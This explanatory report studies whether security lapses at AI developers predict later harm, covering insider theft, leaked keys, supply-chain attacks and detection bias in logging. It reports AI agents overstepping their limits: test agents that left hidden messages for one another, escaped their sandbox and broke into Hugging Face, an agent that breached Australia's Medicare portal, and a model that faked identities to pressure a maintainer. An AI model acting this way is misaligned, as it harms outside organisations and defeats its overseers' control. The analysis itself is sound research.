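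RAND's framework arguably anticipated the recorder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published it in July 2026, about two months before OpenAI found the device, and it treats conversation as one of the main ways secrets leak. But a framework with 44 attack vectors will fit almost any incident, as will a warning that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information. Such a warning can be correct and worth acting on while giving little idea of which company will suffer a theft, or when.

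### Linwei Ding at Google

The Google case is better established because a jury has decided it. According to the federal indictment, Ding was a software engineer who worked on the data centres where Google trains and runs its AI models, and he had access to confidential information about them. Over about a year from May 2022, he copied documents about the chips in those data centres and the software that makes thousands of the chips work together. None of this was a model. It was closer to RAND's category of algorithmic insights, though there was far more of it than someone could pass on by phone.

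According to the indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google's access controls worked in the narrow sense that he was entitled to use the systems, but Google failed to notice what he took out of them. Badge checks also failed, because a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was there when he was in China.

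Google discovered his uploads in stages. In December 2023 it noticed that he had uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. Later that month Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of an AI start-up. It then searched his network activity logs and found the earlier uploads, the first more than 18 months old.

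Tighter internal access limits might have reduced the number of files the engineer could reach, but they could hardly have kept him away from the systems he was working on. The case is therefore fairly weak evidence that broad access predicts insider harm. It is better evidence about monitoring, because Google had the records it needed to find the theft but didn't search them until something else made it suspicious.

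### Cases that are harder to count

Most other disputes concern people changing jobs. In a lawsuit in August 2025, the AI developer xAI accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of copying confidential files about its Grok chatbot before he was due to join OpenAI. Apple makes a much larger claim against OpenAI. *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role* (Mekelburg) reports that Apple accuses OpenAI's hardware chief, a former Apple executive, of moving tens of thousands of confidential files to a personal computer. OpenAI denies needing or wanting Apple's secrets and has countersued. The files concern hardware, and employees allegedly took them from Apple, so the case provides no evidence about access inside OpenAI.

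The contractors who used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work are also hard to classify. They count as insiders under CISA's definition, but they acted more like customers misusing a model than employees stealing secrets. The number of insider cases at AI developers could be one, if only convictions count, or half a dozen under broader criteria.

### The missing comparison

To learn whether broad access predicts insider harm, we would also need to know how broad access was at developers where no such harm occurred. Nobody has published how many employees at each developer can read its main code or its research notes. Loose practices may have been common. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, had spoken to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs. Gladstone had found security practices that it thought would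 alarm professionals, such as staff taking laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work. But it would not say which labs had which problems, to protect its sources, so we can't match its findings with later harms.

According to Reuters, a security start-up called Cathedral Systems said in late October 2026 that it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the intruders accessed business contacts and basic user account records. If Cathedral is right, Anthropic had sensitive discussions on Slack, much as OpenAI did in 2023. There is no publicly known case of an Anthropic employee stealing the company's secrets.

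One of Gladstone's founders said that security was "far lower" at smaller labs than at giants such as Google and Microsoft, but the only conviction is in a case at Google. Google may have had good enough records to support a prosecution. It may also have had more thieves because it had more staff. Its parent company had about 190,000 employees at the end of 2022. A fair comparison would count harms per employee with access, as well as per developer.

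The result can reverse depending on how many of the missing developers had broad access. Suppose there are ten developers, with one insider case at OpenAI and one at Google, and assume for illustration that OpenAI had broad access and Google had narrow access. If only two of the ten had broad access, the rate of harm is one in two among them and one in eight among the rest, a relative risk of 4. If eight had broad access, the same two cases give rates of one in eight and one in two, a relative risk of 0.25, which would make broad access look protective.

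## Exposed credentials, suppliers and test environments

Harm can also start when a customer leaves an access key exposed in public, a supplier's software has a flaw, or a test environment can reach the internet. The dates in these cases are often better documented than in the insider cases, and OpenAI twice had signs of a security gap before the harm occurred. But someone other than the developer is often responsible for the lapse, so it is hard to tell whether badly run developers suffer more harm.

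### Customers' keys

An access key is a long password that lets a customer's software use a model on the provider's servers. The provider uses the key to identify and bill the customer. Anyone who finds the key can use the model in the customer's name, without passing the provider's checks on new customers.

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how a group the company calls Storm-2139 collected customers' credentials from public sources and used them to get into the customers' accounts. The group then changed what the services would produce and resold access, with instructions for making harmful material. Buyers made nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. CyberScoop reports that the accounts produced thousands of images that broke Microsoft's and OpenAI's rules.

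Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024 and seized a website the group relied on. In February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. In a later feature, Microsoft says six people built the tools, ten others allegedly used them, and the group also attacked other companies' AI platforms. Microsoft published an anonymous tip, sent to its lawyers, about a related service with over 3,500 users, but did not confirm the number.

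The customers were responsible for storing their keys safely and failed to do so. The keys must have been public before the group collected them, so the lapse came before the misuse, although nobody seems to have recorded it at the time. This is a well-documented route from a security lapse to misuse of a model, but it isn't evidence that Microsoft or OpenAI had weaker security than their competitors. A provider can limit the damage by searching public code for its customers' keys and cancelling them, or by noticing when a customer's use suddenly changes. To blame the provider, we would need to know how well it did these things compared with other providers.

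Providers with more customers also tend to have more exposed keys. If one business customer in 10,000 exposed a key each year, a provider with a million such customers would have 100 exposed keys and a provider with 20,000 would have two, even if the two companies' own security were identical. A fair comparison would therefore count misuse per customer, as with the web-hosting companies whose size explained most of the abuse on their networks.

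A developer's own mistake can also expose its customers' credentials. Researchers at the security firm BeyondTrust found that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, didn't properly check some of the text it received from outside. An attacker could have used this flaw to steal the credentials that connected Codex to customers' code on GitHub. OpenAI finished fixing it by February 2026, according to VentureBeat, which reports no thefts. Because there was no known misuse, this case doesn't show that lapses lead to misuse. Neither does the Storm-2139 case, which involved misuse but no clear lapse by the developer.

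### Software suppliers and staff devices

Most software includes packages, which are code that other people have written and published. On 11 May 2026 attackers took over the publishing process of TanStack, a popular set of packages for building websites, and released 84 malicious versions in six minutes. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that the wider campaign compromised more than 170 packages that day.

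Malicious code from the campaign reached two OpenAI employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers took a limited amount of credential material from code repositories that the two employees could access. The repositories also contained the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced them and told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June. OpenAI found no misuse of the stolen credentials and no access to customer data.

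OpenAI knew about the missing control before the attack. After an earlier attack through the Axios package, it had sped up its rollout of new security settings, including a minimum age for packages and a check on where they come from. The two devices didn't yet have these settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. The minimum age is probably the setting that would have blocked it, because the malicious packages came from TanStack's real publishing system and carried valid proof of origin. VentureBeat reports that a security firm spotted the compromise within 20 minutes, so even a one-day minimum would probably have been enough.

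This is close to an experiment. OpenAI was introducing the settings in stages, so some of its devices had them on 11 May and others didn't, at the same company and against the same attack. Both infected devices came from the unprotected group. If half of all devices were still unprotected and the settings did nothing, this would happen by chance 25% of the time. If only a tenth were unprotected, it would happen 1% of the time. OpenAI hasn't published the share, or whether the staff who install the most packages were first or last in line. With those figures, this one incident would be better evidence about a specific control than most comparisons between companies. (It would still be evidence about stolen credentials rather than misuse.)

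Sometimes a lapse harms a developer that had no part in it. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects software to AI models. The versions were available for about 40 minutes. The attack led to a break-in at Mercor, a company that supplies training data to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the attackers took four terabytes of data, including material about Meta's training methods. Meta froze its partnership with Mercor. Meta might have chosen its supplier more carefully or shared less with it, but stricter controls on its own servers would not have prevented the theft.

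The same month, Anthropic accidentally published 513,000 lines of code from its coding tool, Claude Code. VentureBeat attributes this to the lack of a human check before release and says it was the second such leak in 13 months. In this case, one lapse did precede a similar one at the same company, but the second was an accidental leak, not misuse. The code was also for a tool that runs on Anthropic's models, not for the models themselves.

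Suppliers can also be a route to a restricted model. For example, contractors used Anthropic's Mythos Preview outside their assigned work, but these contractors already had some access, so they weren't complete outsiders.

### Break-ins by researchers

Security researchers broke into both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Three researchers from Hacktron reached OpenAI's shared code repository on 25 July. They started at the company's public discussion forum, which uses software from the supplier Discourse. Part of the forum's software was out of date, and its login system didn't properly separate forum accounts from OpenAI's other services. There is no public sign that OpenAI knew of either problem beforehand.

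Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* reports that the researchers proposed a harmless change to the private code as proof, then stopped and reported the flaws. OpenAI reportedly fixed them within 14 hours and paid a $6,500 reward. The researchers had needed less than 72 hours and less than $3,000 of AI use, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026).

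Cathedral Systems got into Anthropic through business software that many other companies use. Its staff first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software but failed. They then used AI agents to attack the suppliers' products, and TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that the agents found a way in within 12 hours. This gave Cathedral access to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic says Cathedral didn't reach its source code or model weights.

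The flaws were in the suppliers' products, but Anthropic had connected those products to its internal systems. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have handled its outside software much better, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report. Anthropic says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum.

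Both companies have an interest in how the incident is described, because Cathedral sells cyber defence to the US government and to businesses, and Anthropic's customers need to trust it with their data. But they agree that Cathedral got in and on roughly which systems it reached, which is enough to establish a lapse.

Both break-ins show exposure rather than misuse, and there is no sign that anyone else used the flaws at Anthropic's suppliers. Counting these break-ins as harms would penalise developers for inviting them. Both companies pay outsiders who report security flaws, and a developer that doesn't may have just as many flaws but fewer recorded break-ins. Reported flaws also get fixed, so the developers with the most reports could later suffer the least harm.

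Infobae's writer argues that each AI lab is in effect two companies. One builds the model behind heavy security, and the other handles salaries and licence sales using Slack and other ordinary office software. The break-ins came through the second. The distinction is useful, but the separation is far from complete, since Hacktron reached OpenAI's code and Cathedral reached messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Weak security in a developer's office software may therefore be some evidence that its know-how is at risk, though it is weaker evidence about the safety of its weights.

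### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in breaking into software. Each model worked as an agent, acting on its own inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so the test's safety depended on the isolation.

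Agents in these sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package service that could reach the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | Began leaving messages for one another in Artifactory | No known response |
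| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | One team noticed messages and forbidden internet access around this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights in Artifactory | Investigated an alert and advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Found the intrusion, closed the gaps they had found and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again by a new route | No known response |
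| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No known response |
| 19–21 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | Investigated an alert, made the link to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board during the week of the attack.

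Several parties had lapses. Hugging Face users had exposed their credentials in public, much like Microsoft's customers. The software company JFrog's Artifactory and Hugging Face's own systems had flaws that neither company knew about. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that a customer of the cloud company Modal had let anyone on the internet run code in its test environment, which the agents used to launch attacks. OpenAI's lapse came first, because its agents couldn't have reached any of the others if they had been properly isolated.

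OpenAI accepts in its technical report that its isolation wasn't strong enough. Many tests shared a single credential for Artifactory, which the company removed in July. It has since cut off the highest-risk tests from the internet, including indirect routes, and added a second, independent layer of network controls. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

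### Tests run with Irregular

Other developers' models broke into real companies without having to escape from a test environment. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, with the earliest case dating from April.

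Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for developers, was Anthropic's partner in these tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access. But Tarre (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the models connected to the internet, and that they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. The tests lacked a block on internet access and a check by either company that the block was working. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.

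Six runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six hit the same organisation (Willison, 2026), so the number of incidents could be three or six, depending on the definition. If each run carried the same risk, a developer that ran 1,000 tests with the same misconfiguration would have about a 96% chance of seeing no break-in, so a gap like this can go unnoticed.

Meta and Google had similar incidents in tests that Irregular ran, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). In August Meta disclosed that a misconfiguration had given one of its models internet access, which the model used to hack another company. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two.

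### Security lapses or more capable models?

OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as a "warning shot" about what AI agents can now do, while critics of the industry blame poor security. If the critics are right, developers with weaker test environments should have more such incidents. If the models' new abilities matter most, the same environments may have been harmless a year earlier, and a developer could have an incident simply because it has the best model.

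One argument for blaming security is that OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May, seven weeks before the attack, and one of the company's teams noticed. According to The Indian Express, three people told Reuters that OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed its test environments, that employees often modified such tools for their work, and that OpenAI didn't always test the changes for security problems. The company says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

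That testimony is limited evidence because it appeared about four months after the attack and includes no dates for the missing reviews. A review might also have missed the flaws in Artifactory, which even its maker didn't know about. But a reviewer would have had a good chance of noticing that many tests shared one credential, or that a supposedly isolated sandbox could reach a service with internet access. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the AI security company LangGuard, told The Stack that giving the agents access to such a service was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI says they had access because some tests needed to install packages.

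The tests with Irregular support the critics more clearly. Guessing a password or using one found in a public repository doesn't require an advanced model, and Anthropic's models reached the internet without having to break out of a sandbox.

One further case points the other way. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes. It created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code, according to the Associated Press. There was no accidental gap in the network controls here, so the harm came from the model's behaviour. (A critic could reply that connecting a model without its cyber safeguards to the open internet was itself a lapse.)

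Two comparisons help separate the explanations. The first keeps the model the same and changes the safeguards. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to compromise systems outside the exercise. Adding the instructions and software that surround the models in its coding product could cut the rate to less than a hundredth of that in the bare test set-up. OpenAI's results are preliminary and come from its own experiments, and these safeguards differ from the network controls that failed in July. Still, so large a difference is hard to explain if only the model's ability matters.

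The second comparison is between two models used against the same lapse. The Hacktron researchers first used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to try to exploit the outdated software on OpenAI's forum and failed, then succeeded with its successor, Claude Opus 5. This is a single case, and the researchers may have learned something between the attempts. But it suggests that a better model can let attackers exploit a flaw that had been fairly safe to leave unfixed.

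So both probably matter, and they multiply each other's effects. Some invented figures show how this would affect a study. They give the chance that a series of tests ends in a break-in elsewhere.

| | Weak isolation | Strong isolation | Relative risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older model | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Newer model | 10% | 0.5% | 20 |

A researcher who studied only the older model would conclude that isolation makes no difference, which would be badly wrong for the newer one. Real data from 2023 or 2024 could mislead us in the same way. A study of lapses at AI developers would need to record which models each developer had at the time, because the same lapse may become much more dangerous within months.

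The design of the test also mattered. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the attack, and these made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed on their message board. Agents stuck on tasks that may have been impossible kept looking for ways to cheat. Fewer impossible exercises, or an acceptable way to give up, might have prevented the attack even with the gap in the sandbox still open. A count of security lapses would leave out test design, although a careful developer can control it.

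### One supplier, several companies

The incidents in tests with Irregular could count as seven, three or one, depending on whether we count organisations broken into, developers or testing firms. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, Google's into three and Meta's into one, which makes seven if no organisation appears twice.

Seven is the right number for people whose systems an AI model broke into, but it could be close to one for a study of whether badly run developers suffer more harm. Irregular told the Associated Press that Meta's incident involved the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. So one supplier's mistake seems to have affected at least two developers, whatever the state of their own security. Google's connection is less certain, because Irregular also ran its tests but nobody has said publicly that the cause was the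 same.

By a standard statistical formula, *n* developers that share a supplier provide about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent developers, where *r* runs from 0, if their outcomes are unrelated, to 1, if their outcomes are always the same. Three developers count as 1.5 if *r* is 0.5 and as one if *r* is 1. Nobody knows *r* for Irregular's customers, but three incidents among them are clearly weaker evidence than three independent incidents would be.

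When many developers share a supplier, there are also few others to compare them with. According to Dubach's blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has also mentioned an incident involving Irregular, which it says was separate from the Hugging Face attack. If the leading developers all use the same testing firm, a mistake there can't explain why one has more incidents than another.

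This doesn't excuse the developers, who chose the supplier and could each have checked whether their model could reach the internet. An insurer would also have to treat the incidents as linked, because one mistake could bring claims from several developers. The benefit of sharing a supplier is that a repair there protects every customer.

A shared supplier can make lapses easier to study. The TanStack attackers released the same malicious packages to everyone at once, and the worm reached the French developer Mistral as well as OpenAI. The attackers didn't have to single out OpenAI, so comparing TanStack's users would largely avoid the problem that valuable targets attract more attacks. The comparison would need a list of the companies that use TanStack's packages, including those that came to no harm, and a record of which of them delayed installing new packages on 11 May. Nobody seems to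 have published either.

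## Poor logging and harm that goes unseen

Google could trace Linwei Ding's uploads because it still had network logs from more than 18 months earlier. A company without those logs might have suffered the same theft and had nothing to report. Like other lapses, poor logging can make harm more likely, but it can also keep the harm from being counted, which makes it the hardest lapse to study.

### What a log is good for

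An access log entry typically gives the time, the account, the file or system involved, what the account did and where it connected from. One entry might record that an engineer's account copied a file of model weights to an unfamiliar machine at 2.14 a.m. A reader couldn't tell from that entry whether the engineer copied the file or someone else did so with the engineer's password.

A developer has to log the right systems. If it logs downloads from its main store of weights but not from a backup, it will miss a theft from the backup. It also has to keep the logs long enough. Suppose staff have a 1% chance each day of noticing a particular intrusion, for as long as the records last. They would find 26% of intrusions with 30 days of records and 84% with 180 days.

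Intruders must not be able to alter the log. Someone with administrator rights can often delete the entries about their own activity, so careful companies send a copy to a separate system that those administrators can't edit. Someone also has to read the log, usually with the help of a program that flags unusual events. The number of events makes this hard. If a company records ten million events a day and its program flags one in 100,000, staff get 100 alerts a day, nearly all of them false alarms.

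A good log can deter people from doing harm, help staff discover an intrusion early, and let investigators reconstruct it later. Deterrence is the hardest of these to demonstrate. Ding's indirect route through a notes app suggests that the prospect of monitoring may change how people steal rather than whether they do. Early discovery limits the damage, and reconstruction helps the company fix the weakness. Deterrence reduces the number of incidents that happen, but early discovery and reconstruction increase the number that the company knows about.

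### The intrusion into Microsoft's email service

The best-documented example is the 2023 breach of Microsoft's email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel that investigated major cyber incidents, describes it in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). A hacking group linked to the Chinese government stole a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems used to mark logins as genuine. The group used the key to forge logins and get into the email of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China.

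The US State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff saw unusual activity on 15 June 2023, and the next day an alert rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The rule used a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. The licence alone wouldn't have been enough, because few organisations analysed this log in detail. State investigated even though the rule had raised false alarms before and the new activity could have passed for normal.

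The Commerce Department didn't have the premium licence. On 23 June Microsoft told it that the hackers had taken data two days earlier. Later logs showed that they had first got in on 6 June, 17 days before Commerce heard about it. State, by contrast, told the FBI that hackers had been in its mailboxes since 13 June, two days before its staff noticed. Two departments are a small sample, but the comparison is fairly good because both faced the same attackers and the same flaw. Microsoft then switched on the fuller log for Commerce but couldn't supply past entries because it had never collected them, so Commerce couldn't fully assess the damage.

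Missing logs also left the start of the intrusion uncertain. Microsoft dated it to 15 May, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that it might have begun earlier, since logs were usually kept for only 30 days.

The biggest gap is how the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider. In September 2023 the company said the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. It soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but didn't correct the statement until March 2024. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had stolen the key, and it had no logs to settle the question. The board recommended that cloud companies keep logs of access to such keys for as long as the keys are in use and at least two years afterwards.

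Better logs might not have prevented the theft. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. A separate flaw let a key for consumer accounts also open business accounts. The board blamed a series of avoidable errors and a poor security culture, and found that other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. This supports the idea that badly run companies suffer more harm. But if the State Department had bought the cheaper licence, we might not know about the intrusion.

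The same problem could be worse for model weights. Microsoft learned that someone had its key because the group used it on Microsoft's own servers. A thief could run stolen weights elsewhere, so the developer wouldn't have that clue.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and neither OpenAI nor the government noticed at the time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from emails and texts that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to Medicare's statistics portal. There it found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal program files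 and settings, and created a small test file.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

The break-in happened on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the US). OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later, during a review the company began after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told the government 29 days after that, on 10 September, by emailing an address where the public can report security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, saw the email the next afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

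OpenAI said it delayed telling the government because it was validating and investigating the facts, according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). Microsoft had similarly put off contacting the US cyber agency, CISA, in 2023 until it could confirm more details. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian inquiry that it was better to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

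The Australian government's systems also missed the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach might not have come to light without OpenAI's email, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports.

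This case reflects badly on OpenAI's monitoring, because nobody spotted the break-in for weeks. Its record-keeping was fairly good, since the company still had the records when it went looking. If it had kept them for only 30 days, even a search on 21 July, the day it announced the Hugging Face attack, would have been too late. A developer that had deleted its records would have had nothing to tell Australia, and so would not have been criticised for telling it late.

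### How poor logging can look safe

The number of incidents that the public knows about depends on three things:

known incidents = true incidents × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

One hypothetical developer has weak security and poor logs, and another has strong security and good logs. For simplicity, both disclose everything they find.

| | Weak developer | Strong developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
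| True incidents per year | 4 | 2 |
| Chance of detection | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of disclosure | 100% | 100% |
| Known incidents per year | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The weak developer has twice as many incidents, so the true relative risk is 2. But it has only half as many known incidents, so the observed relative risk is 0.5. Anyone who compared the public records would conclude that weak security and poor logging halve the risk. This distortion is called detection bias, and it occurs because some organisations notice or disclose more of their incidents than others.

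The observed relative risk equals the true relative risk multiplied by the ratio of the two detection rates, and by the ratio of the two disclosure rates if those differ. In this example, it is 2 × (20% ÷ 80%) = 0.5. If the weak developer detected 40% of its incidents, the two developers would look equally safe.

Following one developer over time has the same problem. Suppose the weak developer improves its security and its logs until it matches the strong one. Its true incidents fall from four a year to two, but its known incidents rise from 0.8 to 1.6, so its record looks twice as bad to the public.

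OpenAI's review covers agent tests back to November 2025 and about 50 petabytes of data. The company has notified more than 100 organisations, while Anthropic reported no cases in Australia. We can't tell from the number of notifications whether OpenAI's agents misbehaved more often than Anthropic's or OpenAI searched more thoroughly.

Disclosure could bias the comparison in either direction. A badly run developer may hide more, but it may also have more unhappy employees who talk to reporters. According to the Associated Press, Google disclosed Gemini's break-ins only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. The victim may want silence too. Before the Medicare breach became public, the security chief of Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publicise it without mutual agreement. (Insurance claims don't depend on public disclosure, but the customer still has to notice the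 loss.)

### Estimating what nobody saw

One partial remedy is to count only the harms that outsiders discover. If outsiders notice 10% of the incidents at each of the two imaginary developers, they find 0.4 a year at the weak one and 0.2 at the strong one. The ratio of 2 is correct, but because outsiders miss 90% of the incidents, a researcher needs many more years of data.

This works only if outsiders are equally likely to find each developer's incidents. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found that AI agents had tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June 2026. It couldn't confidently link the attempts to OpenAI, but said they resembled activity it had recently attributed to the company's agents. Because Transluce has studied OpenAI's agents, it may recognise them more easily than other developers' agents, which would make OpenAI look worse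 by comparison. Outsiders would also struggle to find some kinds of harm, such as a recorder hidden in a conference room.

A researcher could instead measure how long a developer takes to discover each incident, since one that usually takes months has probably missed others. For most AI incidents, though, companies give the date of disclosure but not of discovery. For example, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July 2026. The company disclosed the incident 83 days later, but that interval doesn't tell us how long Anthropic took to notice it.

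Even accurate discovery times can mislead, because only discovered incidents have them. If a developer deletes its logs after 30 days, it may find incidents within a month or not at all, and its average discovery time would look very good. Recent incidents cause a similar problem, since those that will take a year to find aren't in the data yet. Using discovery times to estimate how many incidents remain hidden requires assuming that, given enough time, the hidden ones would be discovered in the same pattern as the others.

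Planted test events measure the chance of detection more directly. The security team stages a harmless intrusion, perhaps by copying a dummy file labelled as model weights, without warning the staff who watch the logs. If the staff notice four out of 20 tests, the estimated chance of detection is 20%. A developer with 0.8 known incidents a year would then have about 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 actual incidents a year. With only 20 tests, this estimate is rough. The chance of detection could plausibly be from 6% to 44%, which would mean between about two and 14 actual incidents a year.

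This assumes that staff are as likely to notice a planted event as a real one. After the 2023 intrusion, CISA re-created the email theft using a test account, and Microsoft noticed. But Microsoft had missed the real theft, and by the time of the test it knew what to look for. Testers can also plant only attacks they have thought of. In spring 2026, few testers would have thought to imitate agents leaving one another messages in a package service, as OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face attack.

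The last method compares overlapping lists of incidents to estimate how many are missing from all of them. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by tagging some, releasing them and checking how many of the next catch have tags. Suppose a developer's review finds 20 incidents and outside researchers find 15, with five on both lists. The outsiders found a quarter of the developer's 20. If they also found a quarter of all incidents, there were 60 in total. The two lists contain 30 different incidents, so another 30 would be missing from both.

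This method works only if an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to appear on the second. Dramatic incidents tend to appear on both, and lists often draw on the same news reports. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page includes the Medicare breach, but its inclusion is hardly independent of the press coverage. If ten incidents in the example had been on both lists instead of five, the estimated total would have been 30, with only five missing. So copying between lists would make it look as if few incidents remained hidden. The method also can't count incidents that neither list could include, such as a theft of weights that left no trace in the logs and that the thief kept secret.

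## External security ratings and later breaches

Researchers have recorded signs of weak security at ordinary companies and then counted later breaches, which nobody has yet done for AI developers. They used internet scans, which don't require a company's permission. Companies with worse security later had more breaches, several times more in one large study. But company size may explain part of the difference, and most companies with a bad security score have no breach in the following year.

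### Forecasting breaches from outside

Outsiders can check some of a company's security over the internet. For example, a secure website shows every visitor a certificate, a digital document that proves who runs the site, and anyone can check whether it is valid. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues used such signs to forecast which organisations would later report a security incident.

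The researchers looked for five kinds of misconfiguration, including invalid certificates and mail servers that forward email for strangers, and measured each one once, between February and July 2013. They also used public blacklists of machines that send spam, host phishing pages or probe other networks. They counted each organisation's blacklisted machines every day for 60 days, then calculated how long the bad periods lasted and how often they recurred. Together with the organisation's size, this gave 258 features, or measurements, per organisation.

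Liu and colleagues then collected more than 1,000 incident reports from August 2013 to December 2014 and compared the victims with random samples from about 2.9 million other networks. They trained a program on roughly the earlier half of the incidents and tested it on the later half. It flagged 90% of the later victims and wrongly flagged 10% of the other networks. At a stricter setting, it flagged 88% of the victims and 4% of the other networks. They also used the largest of their three incident databases to test forecasts up to a year ahead, and the program did about as well.

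The comparison behind these results may have been fairly easy. A random network could belong to a business so small that no journalist would report a breach there. The program may therefore have learned partly to recognise organisations large and public enough for a breach to make the news. Predicting which of two similar retailers will have a breach is harder than telling eBay from a random block of internet addresses.

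Liu and colleagues also applied the program to the five biggest breaches of 2014. At one threshold, it would have flagged four and narrowly missed the fifth, at the retailer Target, where the attackers got in through a contractor. The count of four is slightly generous, because the score they show for JP Morgan Chase is that of a hosting company the bank used.

They acknowledge that most incidents go unreported. To test whether this mattered, they relabelled some victims at random as non-victims before training. The relabelling made no difference, mainly because there were so many other networks that a relabelled one would rarely appear in training. But the organisations that miss or hide incidents are unlikely to be a random selection, so this test doesn't rule out detection bias.

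Two of the seven authors were affiliated with QuadMetrics, which Gandal and colleagues list among the companies that sell risk ratings based on such research.

### Misconfiguration on its own

The program's output included each feature group's contribution to its forecasts: 32% for misconfiguration, 30% for the daily blacklist counts, 28% for the statistics about bad periods, and 10% for size.

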